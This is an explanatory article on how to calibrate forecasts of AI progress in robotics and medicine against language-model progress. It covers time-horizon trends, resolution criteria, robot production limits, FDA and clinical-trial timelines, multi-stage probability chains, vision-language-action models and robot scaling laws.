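# How to calibrate forecasts of AI progress in robotics and medicine against progress in language models

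## What it means to calibrate one field's forecast against another's

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. They have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and many people now use that progress to predict timelines for other kinds of AI. A hospital planner sees a model pass a medical exam and has to guess when AI will treat patients. A family with an ageing parent sees the same model write software and wonders when a robot will do the laundry. Both have plenty of data on language models and much less on medical AI or robots, so they are tempted to assume that those fields will advance at the same speed.

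Calibrating a forecast for robotics or medicine against progress in language models means using language models as a reference, much as an engineer calibrates a thermometer against a reference instrument. Whether this works depends on how closely the fields are connected. Forecasters also use "calibrate" in a narrower sense, and that sense provides the test of whether language models were a good reference.

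### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events in robotics and medical AI a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If she is well calibrated, about seven of them should happen. If only three do, she was probably overconfident. If all ten do, she should probably have given them higher chances. We can learn very little about her calibration from one forecast, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

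Ten forecasts are also too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance will get exactly seven hits only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. Those figures also assume that the events are independent, which tends not to be true of forecasts borrowed from language models. If all ten forecasts rest on the belief that robots and medicine will keep pace with chatbots, and that belief is wrong, most of them will fail together, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

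Calibration is also easy to achieve. Suppose 30 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who knows this base rate (how often events of the kind happen in general) can answer 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which 30. A better-informed forecaster gives 90% to 20 of the questions, of which 18 turn out "yes", and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 do. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful because they are sharper. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to a software package for grading forecasts, treats calibration as consistency between forecasts and observations, and sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. For a yes-or-no question, sharpness is how far the forecasts move from the base rate.

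In 2007, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and his colleagues combined calibration and sharpness in a rule that most of the field has since accepted: a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) follows earlier work by Murphy and Wilks in recommending that forecasters achieve calibration before working on sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) uses scoring rules, the formulas for grading forecasts against outcomes, to show that once forecasts are calibrated in a suitably strict sense, making them sharper is equivalent to making their errors smaller.

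For the hospital planner, progress in language models is a reason to move away from the base rate. A forecaster who would otherwise give a robotics milestone a 20% chance, but gives it 85% after watching language models learn to program, has made a sharper forecast. The change is justified only if events forecast at 85% on such grounds happen about 85% of the time.

### Three ways to make the forecast

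Trend extrapolation fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it. Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to collect probability forecasts from specialists, and sometimes also from superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Benchmark tracking follows scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and treats a certain score as the sign that a capability has arrived. People combine these methods. For example, an expert who gives a date for household robots has usually looked at a trend, and that trend usually comes from a benchmark.

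*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is a good example of trend extrapolation. In January 2026 the best measured model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. The length of such tasks had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working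 week. If that means 40 hours, it is about the length she had given a 20% chance of being exceeded, though METR had by then added much longer tasks to the set.

### How fast language models are improving

Cotra's hours are time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The paper came from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. The measure needs some care because so much forecasting now depends on it.

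METR pays professionals to attempt each task, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. The number α reflects how able the system is, and β how steeply its success falls off each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which works out to 2 to the power α/β. For GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, it is about 4 minutes.

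The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the length of time that an AI system can work unattended. The systems usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was erratic on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

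The doubling time is how long a measured quantity, here the time horizon, takes to double. In March 2025 METR put it at about seven months for the years 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) found a similar figure, 196 days, after revising its tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the latest figure, about 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to tenfold.

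METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At today's pace, that error equals a little over four months of progress, which is tolerable for most purposes. The doubling time could also shift if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Most of the human times in the November set of tasks are estimates.

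Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's earlier set of 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for language models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

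A bigger worry is that the trend is based mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train a model by trial and error, and warned that it may not extend to other work. Results on work that is harder to check support this warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this work too, as the best recent one was judged "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

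Even within software and research, AI's time horizons are much shorter on ordinary work than the trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because METR compares AI with a skilled person new to the project, while an employee who finishes a job in nine minutes may have months of familiarity with it. But this probably doesn't explain all of a factor of 30 or 40, and doing laundry or treating patients differs from software tests even more than work at the companies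 that build the models does.

Tasks in robotics and medicine are also harder to learn by trial and error. A camera can check whether a robot has put a plate in the rack, but each attempt takes seconds of real time and sometimes breaks the plate. It may take months to find out whether a treatment worked.

### Three hypotheses

Anyone who uses the language model trend to forecast progress in another field assumes a particular relationship between the two. The three main assumptions lead to different forecast dates.

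1. The other field follows at a fixed lag. Robots, say, retrace the path of language models some number of years behind, speeding up where language models sped up.
2. The other field improves at its own rate. It may show the same kind of steady doubling, but with a doubling time of its own, so the distance to language models grows or shrinks every year.
3. The other field is largely unconnected. Its pace depends on motors, clinical trials, regulators or budgets, and news about language models should hardly move the forecast.

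Suppose, as an invented example, that robots today are at 4 minutes on some comparable measure, where GPT-4 was at its release in March 2023, and we want to forecast when they will reach one hour. Language models reached about an hour in March 2025, so if robots follow them with a fixed lag, robots will take two years. If robots double at their own rate of once a year, they will take about four years, because going from 4 minutes to an hour requires almost four doublings. If the fields are unconnected, the forecaster can't use progress in language models and has to rely on the history of robotics. Many people instead apply language models' current doubling time of 3.6 months directly to robots, which gives 14 months. None of the three hypotheses supports that number unless robots' own doubling time happens to be 3.6 months.

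The two-year answer also has a weakness. Much of the climb from 4 minutes to an hour falls in the range that Nguyen and Fithian found to be nearly flat. Language models got through that range easily, but robot tasks may have no equivalent.

The doubling time for language models has roughly halved since the March 2025 estimate, which makes the hypotheses easier to tell apart. If a fixed lag holds, the same speed-up should appear in the robot or medical data one lag later, and the lag should be the same at every level measured. If the field has its own rate, the lag will change. OpenAI's internal figures already resemble this second pattern. Naam found that the horizon on real tasks in those figures grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Different parts of a field can also fit different hypotheses. Scores on medical exams might track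 language models within months, while the pace at which hospitals adopt the tools bears almost no relation to progress in language models.

### Moravec's paradox

The oldest reason to expect robotics to progress differently from language models comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could already play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort.

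In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, Lambert (2023) notes that the paradox is based on observation, not theory, which limits its use for predicting the future. He still thinks it describes a real barrier. A language model can generate the instruction that the cup is to the left of the sink, but not the voltages to send to a robot's motors. He adds that researchers can collect text from the internet but mostly have to build robot data themselves, one recorded movement at a time.

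If movement is hard for robots because it took so long to evolve, they should trail language models for a long time, however much anyone spends. If it is hard because nobody had recordings of it, the gap could close quickly once companies have gathered enough. Face recognition supports the data explanation. It is an ancient skill, effortless for people, of the kind Moravec said was hard for machines, and phones now use it to unlock. But photographs of faces were plentiful, and recognising a face does not require touching anything.

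Moravec's paradox has different implications for different medical tasks. Working out a diagnosis from a written case is the kind of abstract task that computers could do early, so the paradox gives no reason to expect it to lag far behind language models. The paradox does suggest a long lag for physical tasks such as feeling an abdomen or stitching a wound, as it does for doing laundry.

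## Choosing the event: test result, field performance, authorisation or widespread use

The question "When will robots fold laundry?" doesn't specify what counts as folding laundry, so two forecasters who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has happened. *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), reports that a robot from the company DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, but that no company had put a robot to work on the full range of a household's clothes. "When will AI diagnose disease?" is ambiguous in the same way. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised AI-enabled medical devices 1,614 times by June 2026. Many of these devices are used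 to look for disease in scans, but usually a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

Nobody can score a forecast without resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened. For robots and medical AI, the rule has to start by picking a stage:

- test result: the system succeeds under conditions that testers control
- performance in the field: it works for ordinary customers or patients
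- authorisation: a regulator or certifying body allows its sale or use
- widespread use: a stated share of the people who could use it do so

A test result can come long before field performance, authorisation or widespread use. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a test with tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Robots beat his test within months. But robots at Physical Intelligence, the company he visited, succeeded on average only about 52% of the time on its versions of the tasks, and few families would keep a robot that failed half the time. Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but he didn't specify a stage, so his forecast is hard to score.

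### Writing the resolution criteria

The table splits each question into four, using pneumonia as the example of a "disease". The list of clothes and the speed limit in the laundry test come from Rivière and Denain. The other thresholds are illustrative, and every question also needs a deadline.

| Stage | Folding laundry | Diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | In a home it has never seen, a robot folds 95 of 100 T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters to the satisfaction of most judges, taking at most ten times as long as a person. Nobody touches or steers it. An independent laboratory publishes uncut video. | On 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, an AI system matches the average of ten radiologists, both at catching pneumonia and at ruling it out. It takes under five minutes per image and gets no human help. A peer-reviewed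 paper decides. |
| Field performance | In 100 paying households over three months, robots finish 90% of loads overnight with no remote operator. An outside auditor checks the logs. | At five or more hospitals, the system reports within ten minutes, with no doctor's review, and misses no more pneumonia than radiologists do. The published results of a registered trial decide. |
| Authorisation | An accredited laboratory certifies a robot to fold laundry unattended in homes, under its own safety and reliability standard. The certificate decides. | The FDA authorises a device to report pneumonia without a doctor's review, under its own standard of evidence. The FDA's decision summary decides. |
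| Widespread use | One in ten US households has a robot that folds its laundry every week with no remote operator. A national survey decides. | AI alone writes the final report on 20% of Medicare patients' chest X-rays. Billing records decide. |

These details matter because companies choose what to show. Without the ban on remote operators, a person in another building could do the folding through the robot's arms, and if the video didn't have to be uncut, a company could publish its best attempt sped up tenfold. In medicine, the most important condition is "no doctor's review", since an AI system drafting reports for a radiologist is a very different event from one replacing her.

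Even a careful rule leaves some room for the judge's interpretation. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters put a 74% chance on a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 existing before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). The price is easy to check, and Unitree's G1 humanoid already cost $13,500 in February 2026, so most of the doubt must be about what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning from video. Metaculus lists "resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that make a yes more likely, so the 74% probably depends partly on how generous forecasters expect the judge to be.

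Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), on Nuño Sempere's blog, rely on a "resolution council", a panel that agrees to make a subjective judgement where no published figure settles the matter. That suits a question like whether a shirt looks neatly folded. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the robots' performance, so the question should name the panel's members and give them examples of a pass and a fail.

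### Epoch AI's scale for robots, and one for medicine

Rivière and Denain rate each robot task on a five-category scale. The right-hand column below adapts it to a medical system that makes diagnoses.

| Category | Robot task | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core capabilities remain unproven even in controlled settings. | The system answers exam questions or spots single signs of disease, but cannot work through a whole case. |
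| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. | It diagnoses whole cases, but only tidy ones, or only from the hospital that supplied its training data. |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required capabilities in controlled environments, with reasonable reliability. | It matches clinicians on past records from hospitals that are new to it. |
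| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope. | A few hospitals use it on current patients and track its errors. |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet safety and quality thresholds. | Hospitals use it routinely, with authorisation and with evidence from patients that it works. |

The first three categories divide up the test-result stage, which is useful because ten of the 14 tasks in the February 2026 ratings were still at that stage. The top category falls well short of widespread use, since one commercial product in a few warehouses can be enough to put a task in it. The ratings also depend heavily on how the task is worded. Rivière and Denain kept laundry at "validated in lab" despite DYNA's towel folding, because they had defined the task as folding most kinds of clothing.

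The medical column needs its clause about evidence from patients because a device can be authorised without it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found six with a report of a randomised trial. Nearly half of the devices had no reported study design, so the true number of randomised trials may be higher.

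### How long the later stages take for robots

Robots can't be widely used until factories have built enough of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. It also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every ten months, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling only every eight years. Denain and Rivière trust the humanoid trend least, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

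To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up robot production, they looked at earlier surges. In the Second World War, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8 for US fighter plane production and from 1.32 to 1.91 for Soviet tank production. In the cases they found most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They estimated that if a massive surge in demand for robots arrived at the end of 2027, three years of growth at wartime rates would bring output to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

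Denain and Rivière got lower figures by counting factories and parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Six of these are planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry uses any. Allowing for growth in both factories and parts, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimates leave out robots that help to build other robots, which could speed up production later.

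One in ten US households is about 13 million households. At 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, supplying one to each would take one to three years of global output, and warehouses and factories would be competing for the same robots. So even if a robot passed the laundry test at the end of 2027, a forecast of widespread use before the early 2030s would be hard to defend. A folding machine without legs would need fewer reducers and might reach widespread use sooner.

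### How long the later stages take in medicine

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, and the FDA reviews most AI devices fairly quickly. Of the 1,614 authorisations that Alshahrani counted, 1,553 went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices of low to moderate risk take the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median review for AI devices authorised in 2024 took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo. Premarket approval for devices of all kinds took an average of nearly 599 days in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive (2026), though a few outliers raised that average.

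An AI system that reports pneumonia without a doctor would probably have no close equivalent on the market, so a year or more is a better guess for its review time than five months. Later systems could get through review faster by using the 510(k) route. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants opened product categories in which the FDA then cleared 181 more devices that way. All these review times are measured from the maker's application, so a forecaster has to add the time it takes to gather the evidence.

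Drugs take much longer, which matters for forecasts about medicines that AI helps to design. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase 2 trials check for side effects and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works in a larger group. The table compares the ranges for trial length in the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, with medians from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) and *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

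| Trial phase | FDA | Wong and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | several months | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Phase 2 | several months to 2 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |

Both sets of medians come from the same commercial database. Cho and colleagues often measure a trial only up to the point when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome, which probably explains part of the gap. The disease affects the measured length even more than the method does. In their data, Phase 3 trials averaged 59 months for cancer and 15 months for vaccines.

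It is safer to measure total clinical development time directly than to add up the phases. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found that 405 drugs approved by the FDA between 2010 and 2020 took a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval. The fastest took 984 days. Accelerated approval, a faster route for some serious diseases, cut about three years.

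These durations may now be somewhat too long. In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would by default ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, rather than two main trials (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). But companies often run the two trials in parallel, so dropping one may save more money than time.

### Multiplying the stages

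Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI alone will report a fifth of Medicare patients' chest X-rays by the end of 2032. She gives the test result 80%. If that happens, she gives success in the field 60%; if both happen, authorisation 50%; and if all three happen, widespread use 50%. The chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

or 12%. Someone who read only about the test result might have said 80%. Each figure also has to allow for the calendar. If the test result arrives in 2031, a hospital trial and a year of FDA review will leave almost no time for hospitals to adopt the system.

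Chains like this one have a reputation for giving answers that are too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cites Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. After Trump cleared four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Jeff Kaufman, whose own chain of estimates Yudkowsky also criticised, replied that he would like to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. His request is reasonable because one upset is weak evidence, and the multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

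People find that assumption hard to make. Suppose our forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI diagnosis is easy to bring into hospitals or hard. If it is easy, the chances of passing the four stages are 95%, 90%, 80% and 80%. If it is hard, they are 65%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The averages are 80%, 60%, 50% and 50%, the figures in her chain. But the chance of passing all four is 55% in the easy case and under 1% in the hard one, which averages to 28%, more than double her answer. Her mistake was to use the averages at every stage. Once a system has passed three stages, she should be about 95% sure that she is in the easy case, which makes the chance of passing the fourth 77%, not 50%.

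A chain also gives too low a probability if the event can happen without one of its stages. The FDA often authorises AI devices without a randomised trial, so a system could reach hospitals without the field result in the table. In her original chain, there is a 32% chance that the test succeeds but the field result never comes. If half of those systems still win authorisation, and a fifth of the authorised ones spread widely, the total rises from 12% to about 15%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which a forecaster pushes a probability too high by listing many alternative routes.

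Multiplying the success rates observed in each trial phase can greatly underestimate a drug's chance of approval. Wong and colleagues got 6.9% this way for drugs entering Phase 1, but 13.8% when they followed each drug from start to finish. The product was too low because some successful drugs had no recorded trial in one of the phases, either because data were missing or the company had skipped it. The higher figure depends on their assumption that those drugs passed the missing phase.

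The best check on a chain of stage probabilities is a success rate for the whole path. If none exists, the forecaster can estimate the probability of the final event directly before seeing the product of the stages, or merge two neighbouring stages and see whether the answer changes. Before giving the fourth stage a probability, she should also picture a world in which the first three have succeeded, including the date and the published results. Splitting the path more finely tends to make the forecast worse, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98%, and ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%.

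## How much language model progress carries over to robots

A robot that folds laundry in a home it has never seen has to understand the request, find the clothes, decide what to fold first, guide its grippers to the right places and keep its motors steady. Language models are now fairly good at the first three jobs and poor at the last two. How much we can infer about laundry robots from language model progress therefore depends on which of these jobs the robots still fail at.

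### The layers of robot control

The table divides a robot's control system into four layers, with the instruction "put the plate on the stove" as an example. In robotics, a "policy" is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into the next action.

| Layer | What it does | Does a better language model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Language and scene understanding | Identifies the plate and the stove in the camera image | Only a little, because small models already do this well enough for most tasks |
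| Planning | Puts the steps in order, such as moving a pan off the stove first, and notices when a step has failed | Yes, though long plans still go wrong |
| Movement policy | Moves the hand to the plate, grips it, lifts it and sets it down | Somewhat: learning from web images and text gives the policy a head start, but it learns to move mainly from recordings of movement |
| Motor control | Adjusts the force at each joint so that the robot follows the movement and stays balanced | Hardly at all, because language models are far too slow, though they can write simple control programs |

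Many robots merge some of these layers into one network, but motor control usually stays separate because it has to run so fast. In an essay on how the most capable general-purpose models affect robotics, the blogger ameliakmichael explains that a humanoid's controllers read its sensors and command its joints hundreds to thousands of times a second just to keep it from falling over.

### How developers build a vision-language-action model

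A vision-language-action model handles the movement policy and some of the layers above it. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has been trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on recordings of robots at work to predict the robot's next movements from the camera images and a written instruction.

The main design problem is getting movements out of a network that was built to produce words. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, a report on a new robot model, sort the solutions into three families:

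- **Movements as words.** Developers convert each movement into a series of codes, and the model predicts the codes one after another, as it would predict text. Google's RT-2 works this way. It becomes slow when a robot needs many fine movements per second.
- **A separate action network.** The vision-language model interprets the scene and passes the result to a second network, which produces the movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1 is an example.
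- **A parallel action network.** The second network runs alongside the vision-language model and exchanges information with it throughout. Physical Intelligence's π0 and GigaBrain-0.7 both do this.

The language component of a robot model is often small. π0 used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Helix, from the robot company Figure, used one with 7 billion. ameliakmichael argues that once a model can follow the instruction and find the objects on the table, being better at language or images doesn't necessarily improve its movements. A small model also responds faster and fits more easily on a robot's own computer.

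*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument by adding the same tiny action component to nine open vision-language models, training them all on the same robot recordings and running them in three simulators. In one simulator, the models that were better at answering questions about images also controlled robots better, but there was no apparent relationship in the other two. In one of those two, the smallest model succeeded on 60% of the tasks, while a model 18 times its size succeeded on 45%. Models that had never learned from web images and text did very badly, so that first stage of training clearly matters, but among models that had gone through it, greater general ability was a poor guide to robot control.

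Vision limited the models more than language did. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues further trained a model to predict robot movements from real photographs, then kept its vision component fixed during the main robot training. The success rate rose from 28% to 46% when the extra training had updated the vision component, but barely changed when it had updated only the language component. All the tests were in simulation and used models much smaller than today's best, so they can't rule out that a far stronger model would do better.

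### Language models at the controls

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study that Anthropic published in July, measured carry-over more directly by letting general language models control robots. They tested twelve models from five developers on simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, and on three simulated robots: a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. They also made some informal runs with a real Go2. The models had up to four ways to control each robot:

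- **direct control**, choosing each motor force or hand movement
- **programmatic control**, writing a Python program that then runs the robot
- **reinforcement learning**, setting up a training process in which a new policy learns by trial and error
- **policy control**, giving high-level commands to a policy that someone else has already trained

The overall score averages results across the robots and tasks, except for tests of steering a walking robot. It ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, so it more than tripled within one family of general-purpose models. But the robot and control method affected the results as much as the model did.

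When models controlled the robot arm directly, they succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a simple cursor that it could place on the camera image to read off an object's distance, its success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A forecast about language models controlling robots should therefore specify which tools the models may use.

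Policy control paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed every movement of the arm. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposal. Every language model did far better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct on its own. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode too many good proposals. The language models helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. The strongest ones sometimes succeeded at these, though each had only 36 attempts.

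Results at the planning layer were also mixed. When models steered the simulated Go2 by sending walking commands to a pretrained policy, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, while Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Most failures occurred when the models had to keep track of their position for a long time. On the real Go2, no model completed a lap of the office corridors.

Language models struggle at the motor layer partly because they are too slow. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models made 0.2 to 0.4, roughly 200 to 400 times too few. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next action. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, so faster models alone would not solve the problem. A model can avoid the delay by writing a program to control the robot, because the program runs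 at full speed. With this method, the best models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test.

### The jump in autumn 2026

Newer models have since done much better. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) ranks two general models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above every model built specifically for robots. Its publisher, Playground, evaluates robot models and measures progress by the odds that the leading model outscores π0 on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The faster rate depends heavily on Astra and Fable, which came out within eight days of each other. The best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes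 and $115 of computing.

Language models control these robots by writing code, and Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings across 21 models. This suggests strong carry-over, but Astra and Fable have far higher robot ratings than expected from their coding scores. The table compares Astra and a Google model with their predecessors. On Playground's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of winning by ten.

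| New model | Predecessor | Rise in coding percentile | Rise in robot rating | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points | about 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 64 to 84 | 70 points | about 1.5 |

Gemini improved far more at coding than at controlling robots. Playground suggests that some labs have started to train their models specifically to control robots, though its public data can't confirm this. If this is right, much of the autumn jump came from robotics work inside language model companies. A forecaster should then expect a similar jump from the next general model only if its developer has done similar work.

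### Robot scaling laws

Language models improved so steadily partly because their developers could predict what more data and computing would bring. A scaling law is a formula for that relationship. The usual form is a power law:

error = (A / D)^α + E

Here D is the amount of data, A is a constant, and E is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. With ten times the data, the part of the error above E shrinks to 10^(−α) of its former size, so a larger exponent α means faster improvement. Similar formulas apply to model size and the amount of computation.

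In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) gathered 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models in robotics. Only 13% of the papers tested how performance changes with scale. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to each test that had at least three data points. The table compares their average exponents, without the minus signs, with those Kaplan and colleagues found for language models in 2020. The table's percentages assume that E is zero.

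| Resource multiplied by ten | Robot exponent | Robot failures remaining | Language exponent | Language error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.276 | 53% | 0.08 to 0.10 | 80 to 84% |
| Model size | 0.246 | 57% | 0.08 to 0.10 | 80 to 84% |
| Computing | 0.141 | 72% | 0.05 | 89% |

Sartor and Thompson conclude that performance improves notably faster with scale in robots than in language models. But the robot exponents measure how quickly the rate of failure at a task falls, while the language exponents measure how quickly the error in predicting the next piece of text falls. A language model can become much more capable while its prediction error falls only slightly, so the table doesn't show which field will advance faster.

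The robot figures are more useful on their own. The data exponent averaged 0.389 for tasks like those in the training data and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks. At those rates, halving the failure rate takes about six times as much data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. The figure for unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to a household robot, which meets new rooms and objects all the time.

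High reliability seems to require even more data. The best success rate in each study was 67% on average. Raising that to 99% means cutting failures by a factor of 33, which would take about 300,000 times as much data at the average exponent. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measured curves, which typically cover only a tenfold range of data and often rest on three or four points.

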